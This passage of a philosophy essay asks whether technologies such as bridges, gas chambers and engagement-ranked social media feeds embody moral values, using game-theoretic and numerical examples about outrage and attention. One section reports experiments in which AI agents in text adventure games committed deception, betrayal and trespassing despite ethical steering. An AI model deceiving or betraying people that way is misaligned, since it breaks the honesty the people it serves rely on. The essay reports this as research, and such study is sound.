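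Researchers can establish that a gas chamber's function is to kill people, but they cannot establish by measurement that killing them is evil, which is a moral judgment. Pitt could accept that this is the gas chamber's function and say that our judgment applies only to the people who wanted the killing. Van de Poel and Kroes, whose chapter follows Pitt's in Kroes and Verbeek, answer that we can judge an artefact differently from its makers. If engineers design a pacemaker to save lives but it is more likely to kill its users, we may admire their intentions while having no reason to admire the pacemaker. However, a defender of neutrality can call the pacemaker merely useless, so the example shows that we judge the artefact separately but doesn't settle whether that judgment is moral.

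### Bridges and death camps

The political theorist Langdon Winner made the bridges famous by using them in 1980 to argue that artefacts have politics. He relied on a biography by Robert Caro for evidence about Moses's motives. Heyndels reports that the sociologist Bernward Joerges disputed that evidence in 1999. Critics have doubted both that racism was the reason for the low bridges and that the bridges made the beaches impossible to reach by public transport.

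The dispute matters to what we should say about the real bridges, but it doesn't save the strong thesis, which an imaginary bridge could refute. Miller proposes the Values-Principle, under which an artefact embodies a value if it has physical features that are necessary to perform a value-laden function effectively and that have no other reasonable justification. If Moses had some ordinary reason for building low, the real bridges do not meet this condition. Even the divided bench may not meet it, since bars between seats also give older people something to push against when they stand up.

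Miller draws on Eric Katz's account of the Nazi death camps, whose combination of design features is much harder to explain innocently. Katz compared the camps' furnaces with ordinary crematorium furnaces. The camps' furnaces had more chambers, to speed up the work, and no ornament. They did not keep the ashes of different people apart, because no family would be there to bury the ashes. The builders designed the gas chambers for efficient killing and secrecy.

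Miller argues that it makes a practical difference whether artefacts such as gas chambers are evil or only their uses are. A government might want to build gas chambers in case a plague ever turns most of the population into zombies. If gas chambers are neutral, Miller says, building them in advance is permissible, and we must weigh their possible good uses against the bad ones. If they are evil in themselves, nobody should build them even in an emergency. The difference is probably smaller than Miller suggests. Building is itself an act, and someone who thinks gas chambers are neutral can still condemn building them as monstrous, because mass killing is the only thing they do well.

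Miller replies to the charge of triviality that values in artefacts matter because artefacts last. American attitudes to race changed a great deal after Moses, but the bridges stayed where they were. Lee Koppleman, a planner, remarked that Moses "had made sure that buses would never be able to use" the parkways. Miller's reply applies less well to feeds, because their weights are much easier to change than a bridge, and X has revised its own repeatedly. Some software does last, though. Miller notes that in 2016 computers from the 1970s, with eight-inch floppy disks, still controlled the US nuclear arsenal.

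### Sea dikes, knives and designers' aims

Van de Poel and Kroes first ask what kind of value an artefact could embody. Something has instrumental value if it is good as a means to something else, and final value if it is good for its own sake. Most defenders of neutrality agree that a hammer is a useful means, so the dispute must be about final value. Some things have final value because of their relations to people or other things, as a mother's wedding ring does for her child. Van de Poel and Kroes think artefacts can embody moral values of this kind.

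Their main example is a sea dike. Its function is to protect the land behind it from flooding, which is almost the same as keeping the people there safe. A knife's function, by contrast, is to cut. Cutting bread may help to keep someone healthy, but health is not part of the knife's function, and the maker did not design the knife for it. Similarly, museums use hygrometers to protect paintings, but a hygrometer's function is only to measure humidity.

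They conclude from such cases that an artefact embodies a value if its designers, aiming to promote that value, gave it properties that can achieve or contribute to it in appropriate circumstances. This potential may go unrealised, so a speed bump embodies road safety even if somebody puts it on a racetrack to make the driving more exciting.

Van de Poel and Kroes distinguish dikes from knives by pointing out that legal norms and design requirements for dikes are based on safety. This is their answer to the objection that a dike's function is to hold back water and safety is a further benefit, just as health is a further benefit of cutting bread. A designer who lowers a dike to save money has to show that people will still be safe, but the designer of a bread knife doesn't have to show that it will keep its owner healthy. So to find out which values an artefact embodies, we should ask what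 its designers had to achieve for the design to count as a success.

Klenk (2020), in *How Do Technological Artefacts Embody Moral Values?*, objects that if designers' aims fix an artefact's values at the start, those values are very hard to know and impossible to change. A designer might choose wood because it is cheap, local or pleasant to touch, and no one can tell which from the finished object. If a second manufacturer copies a product for different reasons, two physically identical objects may embody different values. Later uses could not alter an artefact's values either, although people adapt artefacts constantly. Klenk mentions portable cassette players that people used to play religious sermons.

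Klenk reads the condition as necessary for embodying a value, whereas van de Poel and Kroes say that it is sufficient and leave open whether it is necessary. An artefact could therefore gain new values without meeting the condition. Part of Klenk's objection still stands, because an artefact could not easily lose its old values while it kept its designed potential.

The objection is weaker for feeds than for furniture. Engineers redesign a feed every few weeks, so its designers' aims can change with it. They also tend to write down what a change is meant to achieve, because they have to decide what to measure in an A/B test. These records are usually private, though, so outsiders may know as little about the aims behind a feed as about why a furniture maker chose a particular wood.

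### Functions that nobody intended

Heyndels drops the requirement that designers must have aimed at a value, and combines two distinctions to get four types of function. An effect is an aetiological function of a thing if it explains why the thing came to exist or why it still does. Pumping blood is an aetiological function of the heart. A system function is a contribution that a thing makes to what some larger system can do, whether or not this explains why the thing exists. Either type can be intended or unintended:

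| | Intended | Unintended |
|---|---|---|
| Explains why the artefact exists | A dike protects people from floods | A totem pole strengthens a tribe's sense of identity, though nobody in the tribe has noticed |
| Contributes to a larger system | A bench with spikes helps to keep homeless people out of a district | A camera that fails to track Black faces contributes to racial inequality |

Heyndels distinguishes between intended functions that come from the designer and those that come from later users. Alfred Nobel probably did not intend dynamite for killing people, but if its use in killing helps to explain why people still make it, killing is one of its functions. This gives Heyndels an answer to Klenk's objection that embodied values could not change. If most people come to use a well-meant invention for bad ends, the value it embodies can change.

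In 2009 a widely watched video showed an HP camera following a white woman's face but not a Black man's. Heyndels holds that such a product goes against the value of fairness because it contributes to inequality, even if its designers meant no harm.

That seems right about the camera, but artefacts acquire system functions very easily. Heyndels says that the water bottle on someone's desk contributes to the person's family, sports club and employer, and to the global economy. If any harmful contribution made an artefact value-laden, the bottle would embody a bad value whenever its owner worked for a bad company. Heyndels does not say how large or how direct a contribution has to be. Perhaps the line should fall between these two cases, because the camera's contribution comes from a particular fault in how it detects faces, while almost any container would do the bottle's job.

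### What an artefact enables people to do

Klenk's own account relies on affordances rather than intentions. The psychologist James Gibson introduced the term "affordance" for what an environment offers an animal. A chair affords sitting to an adult, but may not to a small child. According to Klenk, an artefact embodies a value if and only if, in some conditions, it gives some group of people an ability that there is reason to respond to positively or negatively. An AK-47 gives people the ability to kill easily, which we have moral reasons to oppose, so on this account the rifle is morally bad. It would be bad even if nobody ever fired it, just as someone can have a tendency to panic in small rooms without ever having been in one.

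The account risks attributing values to every artefact. Klenk discusses a comic film in which a murderer takes years to kill someone with a spoon. Spoons, like rifles, afford killing, but only in absurd circumstances. He therefore asks how many people an artefact would enable to do something, how likely they would be to succeed if they tried, and how normal the circumstances are. He admits that nobody has a value-free definition of "normal" and hopes that a tacit understanding will do. That is enough for rifles and spoons, but people may disagree about what normal use of a feed is, because a feed shows each person something different.

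### Ultrasound, guns and mediation

In his chapter for Kroes and Verbeek, the philosopher Peter-Paul Verbeek argues that technologies mediate between people and the world, and help to shape both. He thinks it is a mistake to look for values in the artefact alone or in the user alone. His main example is ultrasound in pregnancy. By measuring the fold at the back of a foetus's neck, a scan presents the foetus as a possible patient and its parents as people with a decision to make. Nobody forces them to have the scan or an abortion, but once the test exists, declining it is also a decision. Verbeek concludes that moral agency belongs to people and things together, not to things by themselves.

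Miller objects that the analysis rests on experience, and experiences differ. Verbeek has written that a gun turns the person holding it into a potential gunman. That fits Geoffrey Canada's experience of carrying a gun but not Miller's, and it is not clear whose experience should count. The objection has force against the gun example but much less against ultrasound, because anyone can check that ultrasound gives parents a choice they did not have before, whatever they feel about it.

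Defenders of neutrality can also take a weaker position than Pitt's. Klenk counts Martin Peterson and Andreas Spahn among them, and cites their criticism of Verbeek's view of agency. As Klenk describes them, the defenders concede that actions and events involving artefacts can have value, and deny only that the artefact itself can. They can say that the scan changed the choices parents face, for better or worse, and that the scanner is still neutral. This is much easier to defend than Pitt's claim that talk of values in artefacts is trivial. But it lacks most of neutrality's appeal to companies, because it allows us to examine how a design changes what people do.

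### Five verdicts on one feed

Suppose a company's engineers weight replies heavily when ranking posts because replies keep people on the app. They don't want to make anyone angry, but posts that annoy people get replies and therefore rise. Suppose too that the anger harms users. The five positive accounts lead to different verdicts on this feed.

| What matters | Verdict on the feed |
|---|---|
| What the designers aimed at | No bad value so far, since they aimed at engagement |
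| Features that only a value-laden function can justify | No bad value so far, since a heavy weight on replies has ordinary justifications |
| Functions, including unintended ones | Works against users' wellbeing, if evidence shows that the feed contributes to the harm |
| Abilities it gives people | Bad in so far as it lets people who provoke others reach a large audience easily, and good in other ways |
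| How it mediates between people and the world | Not neutral, but neither good nor bad apart from its users |

The first two verdicts do not establish neutrality, because van de Poel and Kroes, like Miller, offer only sufficient conditions. Miller says that the HP camera does not meet the Values-Principle, but still uses the camera as an example of an artefact that reveals its makers' values.

Judging a feed's values by its designers' aims has the awkward consequence that companies get credit for the good they intended but no blame for the harm they didn't. Engagement is not a moral value, so a company that pursues it for money embodies nothing good or bad in its feed. A company that sincerely designs a feed to bring friends together, and partly succeeds, can claim to have embodied friendship, while the anger the feed also causes counts only as a side effect. The test is still useful in some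 cases. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, for instance, designed their ranking system to give users control, and it seems able to do so.

Klenk's account has the opposite problem. It starts from what people can do with an artefact if they want to, so it works well for someone who wants to enrage strangers and can do so more easily on this feed. But it is less useful for explaining what happens to a man who opens the app to look at photographs of his sister's children and closes it angry. He wasn't trying to get angry, and "the ability to become angry" doesn't describe what happened to him well. Functions describe his case better, because an artefact can have an effect on people who do not want it.

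The answer also depends on what counts as part of the artefact. Ranking code can't make anyone angry without posts to rank, a record of past responses, and staff to run it. Heyndels notes that neutrality is much harder to defend if "technology" includes the people and organisations around an artefact, but it is then less surprising to find values in it, since people obviously have them. For a feed, the weights and the trained model are the fairest things to examine, because they are part of the software on anyone's definition and, as in the earlier example of two posts, they affect what people see.

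### From an A/B test to a function

Engineers often keep a change to a feed because engagement rose in an A/B test. If engagement rose because the change made people angry, then provoking outrage seems to be part of the reason the feature still exists. An effect that helps explain why a thing still exists is one of its aetiological functions, even if nobody intended it. The feature would be like the totem pole, which survives partly because of an effect the tribe has not noticed.

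An effect can accompany success without explaining it. A heart pumps blood and makes a thumping sound, but only the pumping explains why animals have hearts, even though every heart that evolution favoured also made the sound. So we have to ask whether outrage helps explain a recommender system's success or only accompanies it.

Suppose a recommender system's engineers keep any change that adds at least two replies per thousand visits. They give replies more weight in the ranking, and replies per thousand visits rise from 100 to 104. If three of the four extra replies are angry, the change would have added only one reply without them, and the engineers would have dropped it. In that case, the change survived because it provoked outrage. If only one of the four is angry, the change would have added three replies without it, and the engineers would still have kept it. Outrage is then a side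 effect, like the sound a heart makes as it pumps blood.

The test gives the same result in both cases, 104 replies against 100, so an A/B test that only counts replies cannot establish that a feature has the function of provoking outrage. Evidence that users are angry cannot establish this either. To tell the two cases apart, the engineers could add a third group of users who get the new weight but with anger-provoking posts filtered out. If the gain mostly disappears in that group, outrage probably produced it.

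The engineers don't care about outrage and would have been just as pleased with friendly replies, but what counts is how the feature actually came to survive. Similarly, the heart survived because it pumped, although evolution would have favoured any organ that moved nutrients around the body equally well.

A better objection is that functions normally set a standard, so a heart that stops pumping has failed. If the reply weight stopped provoking outrage and drew the same number of friendly replies, nobody at the company would report a fault, and it would be odd to call the weight broken. But the totem pole wouldn't be broken either if the tribe stopped feeling united by it. Unintended functions of this kind explain why something has lasted but don't set a standard for how it should work. Heyndels uses malfunction to show that artefacts are more than physical objects, and explanation to identify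 unintended functions, but an artefact can lose a function that explains why it has lasted without malfunctioning.

So provoking outrage can be an unintended function of a feature that engineers kept after an A/B test, if they would not have kept it without the outrage. It doesn't follow that provoking outrage is a function of the whole recommender system, just as glowing red is the function of a brake light but not of a car. The system may survive mainly because people find things they like in it and advertisers pay for space. Provoking outrage would be a function of the system only if a large share of its features had survived because they provoked outrage.

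An unintended function can also become intended. Suppose an analyst discovers that the extra replies come from outrage and tells the engineers. If they keep the feature for some other reason, they knowingly tolerate the outrage. If they keep it because outrage brings replies, they are using outrage as a means, and people intend the means they choose. In the second case, the feed embodies a bad value even by the test of designers' aims, if provoking people for money is bad. X's engineers can hardly claim ignorance, since the company's former head of product has publicly linked the reply predictor to ragebait.

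Whether the function is bad is a separate question. A feature that survived because of anger about real injustices would have the same function as one that survived because of insults, but we would judge the two features differently.

### Systems that rank options by a moral model

Pitt's examples are bridges, stadiums and fighter jets, none of which chooses between options. In *Can Artificial Intelligence Embody Moral Values?*, Swoboda and Lauwaert (2024) argue that AI systems that do choose are a problem for Pitt's view, given his own account of values. On that account, values lead people to prefer some states of affairs and to act accordingly. An artificial agent, a system that pursues a goal with some independence, also ranks options and acts on the ranking. Swoboda and Lauwaert say that if the ranking follows a moral value, the agent embodies that value.

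They count a system only if it has an internal model that represents moral considerations and affects its choices. A cash machine reports your balance truthfully, but it doesn't qualify because honesty plays no part in how it works. One method is to add an "artificial conscience", a language model that scores how immoral each possible action is. The score lowers the reward that the agent expects from bad actions, so the agent picks them less often. Another method is to instruct a language model to act ethically.

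Their evidence comes from experiments by Pan and colleagues on 134 text-based adventure games, in which players often do better by lying, stealing or killing. Pan and colleagues counted thirteen kinds of violation. An agent with an artificial conscience committed fewer violations of ten kinds than the same type of agent without one, but more deception, betrayal and trespassing. When an agent built on GPT-4 was given ethical instructions, it committed slightly more deception but fewer violations of every other kind.

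The results show that designers can make a system's choices more ethical in a fairly predictable way, but not that the values belong to the system. The artificial conscience learned from scenarios that people had labelled according to their moral intuitions, so Pitt could still say that the values are those people's. That reply doesn't settle the question, since children also learn honesty from other people, and we do not say that a grown woman's honesty belongs to her parents. But she can endorse honesty, and Swoboda and Lauwaert do not claim that their agents have consciousness or beliefs. If endorsement needs either, their agents have no values as Pitt defines them.

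An ordinary feed also ranks options, but by predicted responses. It has no model of whether a post is cruel or unfair unless engineers add one. Swoboda and Lauwaert's argument therefore covers a feed that scores posts for honesty or kindness, but not one that ranks only for engagement. They present their work as extending van de Poel's 2020 argument that AI systems can embody values. They read him as requiring that designers intended the value, and leave open whether this is necessary.

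In *AI, Control and Unintended Consequences*, van de Poel argues that building moral reasoning into machines may well produce more unintended consequences and leave people with less control. He would rather have people set "meta-values" to govern how AI systems develop, and experiment with the systems responsibly. Someone can therefore believe that a feed could embody kindness and still prefer to leave judgments about kindness to people.

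## Harm without ill-intentioned users

Pitt and his critics argue about whether anyone can find a value in an artefact. David Morrow sets that question aside and argues against the bad-user claim that an artefact has bad effects only if its users are wicked or ignorant.

### The thesis that Morrow attacks

In *When Technologies Makes Good People Do Bad Things*, Morrow (2013) states this view precisely: an invention can make things worse on balance only if people's preferences about using it are "vicious", or if people with "minimally decent" preferences use it in ignorance. It can make things better on balance only if people's preferences are minimally decent, or if people with vicious ones act in ignorance.

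A preference is vicious if simply having it deserves condemnation, as a wish to see an innocent person hurt does. Every other preference counts as minimally decent. Morrow deliberately sets this standard low, so people can meet it even if they are unwilling to make big sacrifices for strangers, give up on diets or can't wait for things they want, because we don't condemn one another for such failings. Only preferences that affect how people use the invention matter, so an assessment of umbrellas would consider the wish to stay dry but ignore a taste for pizza.

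The clause about ignorance covers cases like thalidomide, an anti-nausea drug whose makers and users may have meant well but did not know about its disastrous side effects.

The argument for the neutrality thesis is that an invention has no effect until somebody uses it or reacts to the chance that somebody will. If the effect is bad, either the user knew it would be and went ahead, and so wanted something bad, or the user didn't know, and ignorance explains the harm. This argument applies to every invention, whatever it is. By this reasoning, even the Nazi gas chambers were neutral, since nobody would have built them without vicious preferences.

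The argument's weak point is the step from knowing that an effect will be bad to wanting it. A commuter knows that her car pollutes the air, but she wants to get to work and would be glad if the car didn't pollute. Morrow's counterexamples involve people who, like her, foresee a bad effect without wanting it.

### How an invention changes what people do

Morrow borrows a model from microeconomics in which an invention lowers the cost of reaching some goal, counting time, effort and discomfort as well as money. The internet, for example, made it less painful to live far from one's family, and also to say hurtful things to strangers. When the cost of one option falls relative to others, people tend to choose it more often.

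His example is Iris, a lover of musicals who lives three hours from New York. Suppose she values a Broadway show at 10 and a local show, which requires no travel, at 6, and each hour of travel subtracts 1. The six-hour round trip reduces Broadway's value to 10 − 6 = 4, so she sees the local show. If a fast train cuts the journey to an hour each way, Broadway is worth 10 − 2 = 8 and she goes. The train changes what she does without changing her tastes or forcing her to do anything. An argument built on this model can therefore work even if feeds don't change people's preferences at all.

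One person's use of an invention can also change how much work other people must do to get the same result. After large farms bought mechanical tomato harvesters, the price of tomatoes fell. A small farmer who still picked by hand then had to pick more tomatoes to earn a hundred dollars, although nothing on her own farm had changed.

### Fishing boats and publishers

A collective action problem arises when everyone in a group would gain if all of them cooperated, but each does better by not cooperating. Morrow's main example is fishing. Industrial gear makes it easy to overfish a large fishery, which crews with traditional gear can hardly do. All the crews would be better off in the long run if each took only its share and let the fish recover. But once enough boats take more, a crew that holds back loses fish today and saves none for next year. The crews' desire to make a living is decent,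 and they may understand exactly what is happening to the fish.

Something similar can happen to people who write for a feed. In an invented example, two publishers can each write calmly or write to provoke outrage. The numbers are illustrative and stand for everything a publisher cares about, such as income and reputation.

| What a publisher does | What the other does | Earnings before engagement ranking | Earnings after |
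|---|---|---|---|
| Calm | Calm | 10 | 10 |
| Calm | Outrage | 8 | 4 |
| Outrage | Calm | 9 | 14 |
| Outrage | Outrage | 7 | 7 |

Before the change, each publisher earns more by writing calmly, whatever the other does (10 rather than 9, or 8 rather than 7), so both write calmly and earn 10. After the change, each earns more from outrage, whatever the other does (14 rather than 10, or 7 rather than 4), so both turn to outrage and earn 7. Each publisher is still trying to earn as much as possible, and each can see that both would be better off if they both wrote calmly.

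In this example, engagement ranking had to change two payoffs to make outrage each publisher's best choice whatever the other did. It raised what a publisher earned by provoking people while its rival stayed calm, and it lowered what a publisher earned by staying calm while its rival provoked people. With only the first change, a publisher facing an outraged rival would still have earned 8 by staying calm, so one of the two would have stayed calm. With only the second, outrage against a calm rival would still have earned only 9, so two calm publishers would have had no reason to change.

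The table leaves out the readers, so it does not prove that the ranking made things worse on balance. Readers who learned more from the angry posts might have gained enough to outweigh the publishers' loss. But if readers would also have preferred calmer posts, the example contradicts the thesis, since everyone involved is decent and well informed. An important difference from the fishery is that engineers choose the weights that determine how much publishers gain from angry posts, whereas no engineer decided how fast fish breed.

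### The pull of immediate rewards

Morrow's other kind of case involves one person at a time. Most people prefer a reward now to a reward later, often so strongly that they end up worse off. Television offers easy entertainment right away, while learning a language or joining a local organisation can be dull at the time but may be worth far more in ten years. By making the immediate reward larger, television can lead people to give up activities that would have done them more good. Cheap junk food works in much the same way.

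The two kinds of problem can make each other worse. As more people stay at home with their screens, community meetings become less rewarding for those who still go, so more of them stay at home too. Practical Ethics, a blog at Oxford University, compares social media platforms to slot machines, which hold people's attention with intermittent rewards, and likewise argues that effects on individual users add up to effects on groups.

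In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) build a mathematical model of a feed that includes this pull. They start with a party guest who eats a whole bowl of crisps. The host could conclude that the guest loves crisps and refill the bowl, while the guest hopes somebody will take it away. If the guest had emptied a bowl of salad instead, the host would probably be right to refill it.

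In the model, each user has an impulsive side and a considered side. If a post appeals to the impulsive side, the user goes on to the next one without thinking about it. Otherwise the considered side decides whether to stay. The researchers treat the considered side's preferences as what the user really wants. Four quantities matter:

- v is the average value of a post to the considered side, while it is still interested.
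- W is the value of whatever the user would otherwise be doing for that time.
- q is the chance, after each post, that the considered side still wants more.
- p is the chance that a post hooks the impulsive side, which the researchers call "moreishness".

The considered side stays interested for 1/(1 − q) posts on average. After that, impulse keeps the user there for another p/(1 − p) posts, which bring no benefit and take up time worth W each. So for anyone who visits:

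average session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

average net benefit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

Suppose that v is 3, W is 1 and q is 0.8, and that engineers gradually make the feed more moreish.

| Moreishness (p) | Posts per session | Net benefit to the user |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 9 |
| 0.8 | 9 | 6 |
| 0.9 | 14 | 1 |
| 0.92 | 0 | 0, because the user stops visiting |

A user's engagement can keep rising while she gets less and less out of the platform, until she quits. Someone tracking only the length of her sessions would think she was getting happier each month until she deleted her account.

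The company in this model wants its users to be happy, but it sees only how long they stay, and sessions of the same length can benefit users by different amounts. If the posts had no moreishness but held the considered side's interest for longer, with q at about 0.89, sessions would also average nine posts, but the user's benefit would be 18 instead of 6.

According to Kleinberg and colleagues, engagement can be a good proxy for users' benefit. If no post is very moreish and all posts are about equally valuable, maximizing engagement comes close to maximizing benefit. If more moreish posts are also more valuable, engagement and benefit can rise together for a while. A company can look for signs that engagement is a bad proxy, such as longer sessions but fewer visitors, or many people leaving as soon as the app suggests a break.

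The model fits Morrow's argument well in one respect, because the user's ignorance can't explain why she gets so little out of the feed. She knows roughly how long she will end up staying and visits anyway, since the visit as a whole is worth it to her. But she also stays away whenever she expects a visit to leave her worse off, so on average the feed never harms her compared with having no feed. The change that makes the feed more moreish does harm her, reducing her benefit from 10 to 1. The model is therefore a counterexample to the thesis only if we count the new ranking, rather than the whole feed, as the invention. Morrow's definition allows this, since it covers any innovation that helps some people reach a goal more efficiently, and the new ranking helps the company increase engagement.

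### Attention as a moral skill

Morrow's model keeps people's preferences and abilities fixed. In *Attention, moral skill, and algorithmic recommendation*, Schuster and Lazar (2024) worry that relying on recommender systems makes people worse at noticing what matters morally. They regard good attention as a skill that people learn by practice, like repairing bicycles.

They describe a swimmer who sees a small child struggling in shallow water. The swimmer ought to notice her, but noticing is not enough. He might be so absorbed in his lap time that he responds slowly. He might have to force himself to concentrate on something that should grip him at once. Or he might watch her closely only because he is her babysitter and fears legal trouble. So attention can go wrong in its object, its degree, its kind or its reasons.

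A feed that ranks for engagement can easily lead people to pay attention to the wrong things, or to pay them the wrong amount of attention. Suppose a woman posts about her divorce and her depression, and a friend of hers is more likely to click on a story about how a star of the 1990s looks now. The feed will tend to show him that story instead of her post, even though he cares about her and a weakness for celebrity gossip is hardly a vice.

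Schuster and Lazar think something would be missing even if the feed always showed a user the right posts. If he thinks of his friend only when her posts appear, he will forget her when they stop. They also expect the skill of directing one's own attention to fade without practice, as drivers of automatic cars get worse at changing gear. People who supervise partly automated cars tend to stop watching closely enough to step in when something goes wrong, and people who let a feed direct their attention may become complacent too.

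Feeds can also exploit people's moral reactions. Moralized posts tend to get more engagement, so ranking favours them, which gives creators a reason to write more. If so, something like the shift in the two publishers' earnings happens on real feeds.

Schuster and Lazar admit that their evidence is indirect and correlational, and they complain that platforms do not give outsiders the access needed for better studies. The comparison with driving is also weaker than it looks. A driver with an automatic car may never change gear again, but people who use feeds still have to notice colleagues, children and neighbours all day. The claim that feeds misdirect attention is better supported than the claim that they weaken the skill, because a system built to maximize engagement will show people what is morally important only when it also happens to be engaging.

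Newspapers and politicians competed for attention long before feeds did. But Schuster and Lazar argue that few things before recommender systems could combine a close friend's knowledge of a person's weak spots with a billboard's reach.

### Whether people who know share the blame

In a 2017 post on the website of the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, the philosopher John Danaher agrees that technology is often value-laden but doubts that Morrow's users are so innocent. He thinks a fisherman deserves some censure for carrying on if he knows that his catch adds to overfishing and understands why everyone else is overfishing too. He says the same of himself when he streams a series all afternoon instead of doing something more important, though he would forgive the occasional lapse.

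Morrow anticipates the complaint and gives two replies. First, he says morality can demand only so much of people. They may give some extra weight to their own families and projects, and it would be harsh to condemn someone for refusing a sacrifice that would achieve almost nothing. Second, he regards impatience as a foible that leads to poor choices, and doubts that it is a moral failing.

The reply about sacrifice is strongest when many people are involved. In the publisher example, if one publisher turns calm and the other does not, the calm publisher's earnings fall from 7 to 4 and its rival's rise from 7 to 14. Still, half of what readers see would be calmer, and a rich publisher could perhaps afford the loss. If there were ten thousand publishers, readers would hardly notice that one had changed. Danaher's objection therefore has more force against a few large publishers than against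 ordinary people who post.

People who know about a collective problem can also support a rule that binds everyone, which is easier than making a sacrifice alone. A fisherman can support a quota for every boat, and the two publishers would both gain from an agreement to stay calm. Someone who opposes any such rule to keep taking more than his share seems greedy, and Morrow counts greed as a vice. But a person who supports the rule, and keeps fishing until it exists, seems decent enough.

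In his other reply, Morrow grants for the sake of argument that selfishness and impatience are condemnable. Nearly everybody has these failings, so blaming them for every harm amounts to saying only that technology would be neutral in a world of "moral and rational saints". He compares this to saying that the trouble with a toxic insecticide is people's susceptibility to it. The comparison is imperfect because people have some control over their greed but none over how their bodies react to poison. Still, an engineer choosing between two designs has to expect ordinary people to use them, just as a chemist has to expect that people exposed to an insecticide will have ordinary bodies.

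Danaher also thinks that the clause about ignorance makes neutrality too easy to establish. He would count ignorance in favour of neutrality only when the ignorant person is to blame for it. Another reason to distrust the clause is that a feed can cause the ignorance. The man who doesn't know about his friend's divorce may be ignorant because the ranking showed him a celebrity instead of her. It would then be odd to say that his ignorance, rather than the feed, explains why he never called her.

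Defenders of neutrality can also accept everything Morrow says about behaviour but deny that it reveals any value in the artefact. Mirzamohammadi and Taqavi (2025), in *The Ethics of Technology*, take roughly this position when they compare Pitt with a later chapter by Morrow, "The Values Built into Technologies", from Robson and Tsou's *Technology Ethics* (2023). As they describe it, the chapter adds accidents as a third way in which technology can lead well-meaning people into harm, since it can make people's mistakes more frequent or more serious. The chapter also uses the example of social media, where designers want people to interact and users want to keep in touch, but the result can be uniform opinions and a great deal of anger.

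Mirzamohammadi and Taqavi side with Pitt, arguing that observations about behaviour can't prove that technologies have values of their own. That seems right, and Morrow's examples don't refute the strong thesis. But someone can agree with Pitt and still reject the claim that technologies cause harm only when their users have bad intentions.

### Inventions that make good behaviour easier

Nearly all of Morrow's examples involve harm, but he notes that some inventions help people overcome collective action problems, and Danaher develops this point. For instance, cheap monitoring makes agreements easier to enforce, so fishing crews could trust one another to keep to a quota. Danaher adds that if users do not deserve all the blame for technology's bad effects, the same is true of credit for its good ones.

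Small design choices can matter. Morrow imagines a website with information about political candidates. If it takes time and expertise to use, organised interest groups will use it and most voters will not bother. Making it easy to use will draw in some ordinary voters, even though they care no more about politics than before. Schuster and Lazar hope for something similar from assistants built on language models, which would ask people what they care about, choose posts accordingly and explain their choices.

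A company could also try to help the two publishers by changing its ranking again. It would have to lower what outrage earns against a calm publisher from 14 back to 9, and raise what the calm publisher earns in that case from 4 back to 8. Both changes are needed, because with only the first, the first publisher to turn calm would still earn 4 instead of 7. With both, calm would be the better choice whatever the other publisher did, and each would go back to earning 10, even if they were greedy and cared nothing for their readers.

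## Whether treating all content alike makes an algorithm neutral

For the 2020–21 school year, school boards in the Toronto area assigned online pupils to virtual classes in alphabetical order. The boards could not hire enough teachers in time, and the classes at the end of the alphabet got theirs last. Catherine Stinson (2025), in *Fuck the Algorithm*, reports that pupils whose surnames began with Z waited an extra two weeks for lessons to start. The overwhelming majority of them were Chinese-Canadian.

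The boards applied the same rule to every child, and the rule did not mention race. This was procedural neutrality, which means applying one rule to all items or people, whatever the results. A rule applied this way can still be value-laden, in which case it is not morally neutral. A company that says its algorithm treats all content alike is claiming procedural neutrality, but listeners often take the claim to establish moral neutrality as well.

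Stinson, a philosopher at Queen's University in Canada, does not think alphabetical order is unfair in itself. It harms nobody at a conference registration desk. She once supervised an exam in a hall where about 80 students had surnames beginning with Z and all but one were Asian, but their hall had the same lighting and desks as the others. The order becomes a problem when something is scarce and the people at the end get less of it. In US census data from 2000, 6.8% of people who identified as Asian or Pacific Islander had surnames beginning with X, Y or Z, compared with 0.75% of white people.

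A random order would have delayed just as many children, because the boards were short of teachers, so the alphabetical rule may not have increased the total harm. But it determined who was delayed, and it put much of the delay on one ethnic group. A school that used alphabetical order for everything would also put the same children last every time, which repeated random draws would not.

Procedural neutrality is easy to achieve because any program applies its rules to all its inputs. If a feed's code doubles the score of any post written by the company's owner, it applies that rule to every post, but only the owner benefits. A company that says it treats all posts alike therefore tells us nothing unless it also says which facts its rules ignore, such as an author's race or a post's subject. Even then, the results can depend on a fact that the rules ignore, as they did in Toronto.

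### Whether bias lies only in data or people

In June 2020 a tool for sharpening blurred photographs turned a recognisable picture of Barack Obama into a white man. Yann LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist, wrote that machine-learning systems "are biased when data is biased". He explained that the tool's developers had trained it mainly on pictures of white people, and that the same system trained on pictures from Senegal would make everyone look African.

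LeCun may have been right about the photograph tool, but data is not the only source of bias. Stinson points out that correcting the data in Toronto would have meant changing children's surnames. The boards' list of names was accurate, and the bias came from the rule they applied to it.

Part of the disagreement is about what "algorithm" means. People who say that algorithms cannot be biased often mean pure mathematics, such as addition, which nobody considers unfair. Their critics often mean a whole system, such as face-recognition software together with the police force that uses it, which can be unfair. Stinson uses the word for something in between, a set of rules for a particular task. In this sense, alphabetical order can be a fair algorithm for handing out name badges but an unfair one for assigning teachers.

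Stinson's title comes from a slogan that British students shouted in 2020, after the authorities cancelled final school exams because of the pandemic and used a statistical model to adjust teachers' grades. If no pupil at a school had ever earned the top grade, the model could not predict that grade for anyone there, however good the pupil's own record. Pupils at private schools gained on average, while those at state schools in poor neighbourhoods lost. The authorities applied the same model to everyone, and it used every school's past results. Stinson argues that the bias lay in how closely the model tied each pupil's grade to the school's past results, since a grade is supposed to reflect the pupil's own achievement.

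Batya Friedman and Helen Nissenbaum set out the best-known classification of such problems in 1996. They hold that a system discriminates unfairly if it denies people something good, or assigns them something bad, on unreasonable or inappropriate grounds. This definition does not require anyone to have intended the result. They sort bias by its source:

- Preexisting bias comes from society or from the people who design a system, and usually exists before the system does.
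- Technical bias comes from the technology, for instance when a screen is too small to show every option or when an algorithm does not suit its task.
- Emergent bias appears when people use the system, often because they differ from the users whom the designers expected. Written instructions, for example, are no help to people who cannot read.

One system can fit all of these descriptions. Stinson's example is Street Bump, an app that used phones in moving cars to detect damaged roads so that a city could allocate repairs more fairly. Wealthy neighbourhoods had more smartphones, so they reported more bumps. Phones were unequally distributed before the app existed, the app depended on a particular kind of phone, and its designers misjudged who would have one.

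Stinson therefore distinguishes where a bias is located from who is responsible for it. A ranking rule can be biased even if its engineers were careful and had good intentions.

### How an early lead can last

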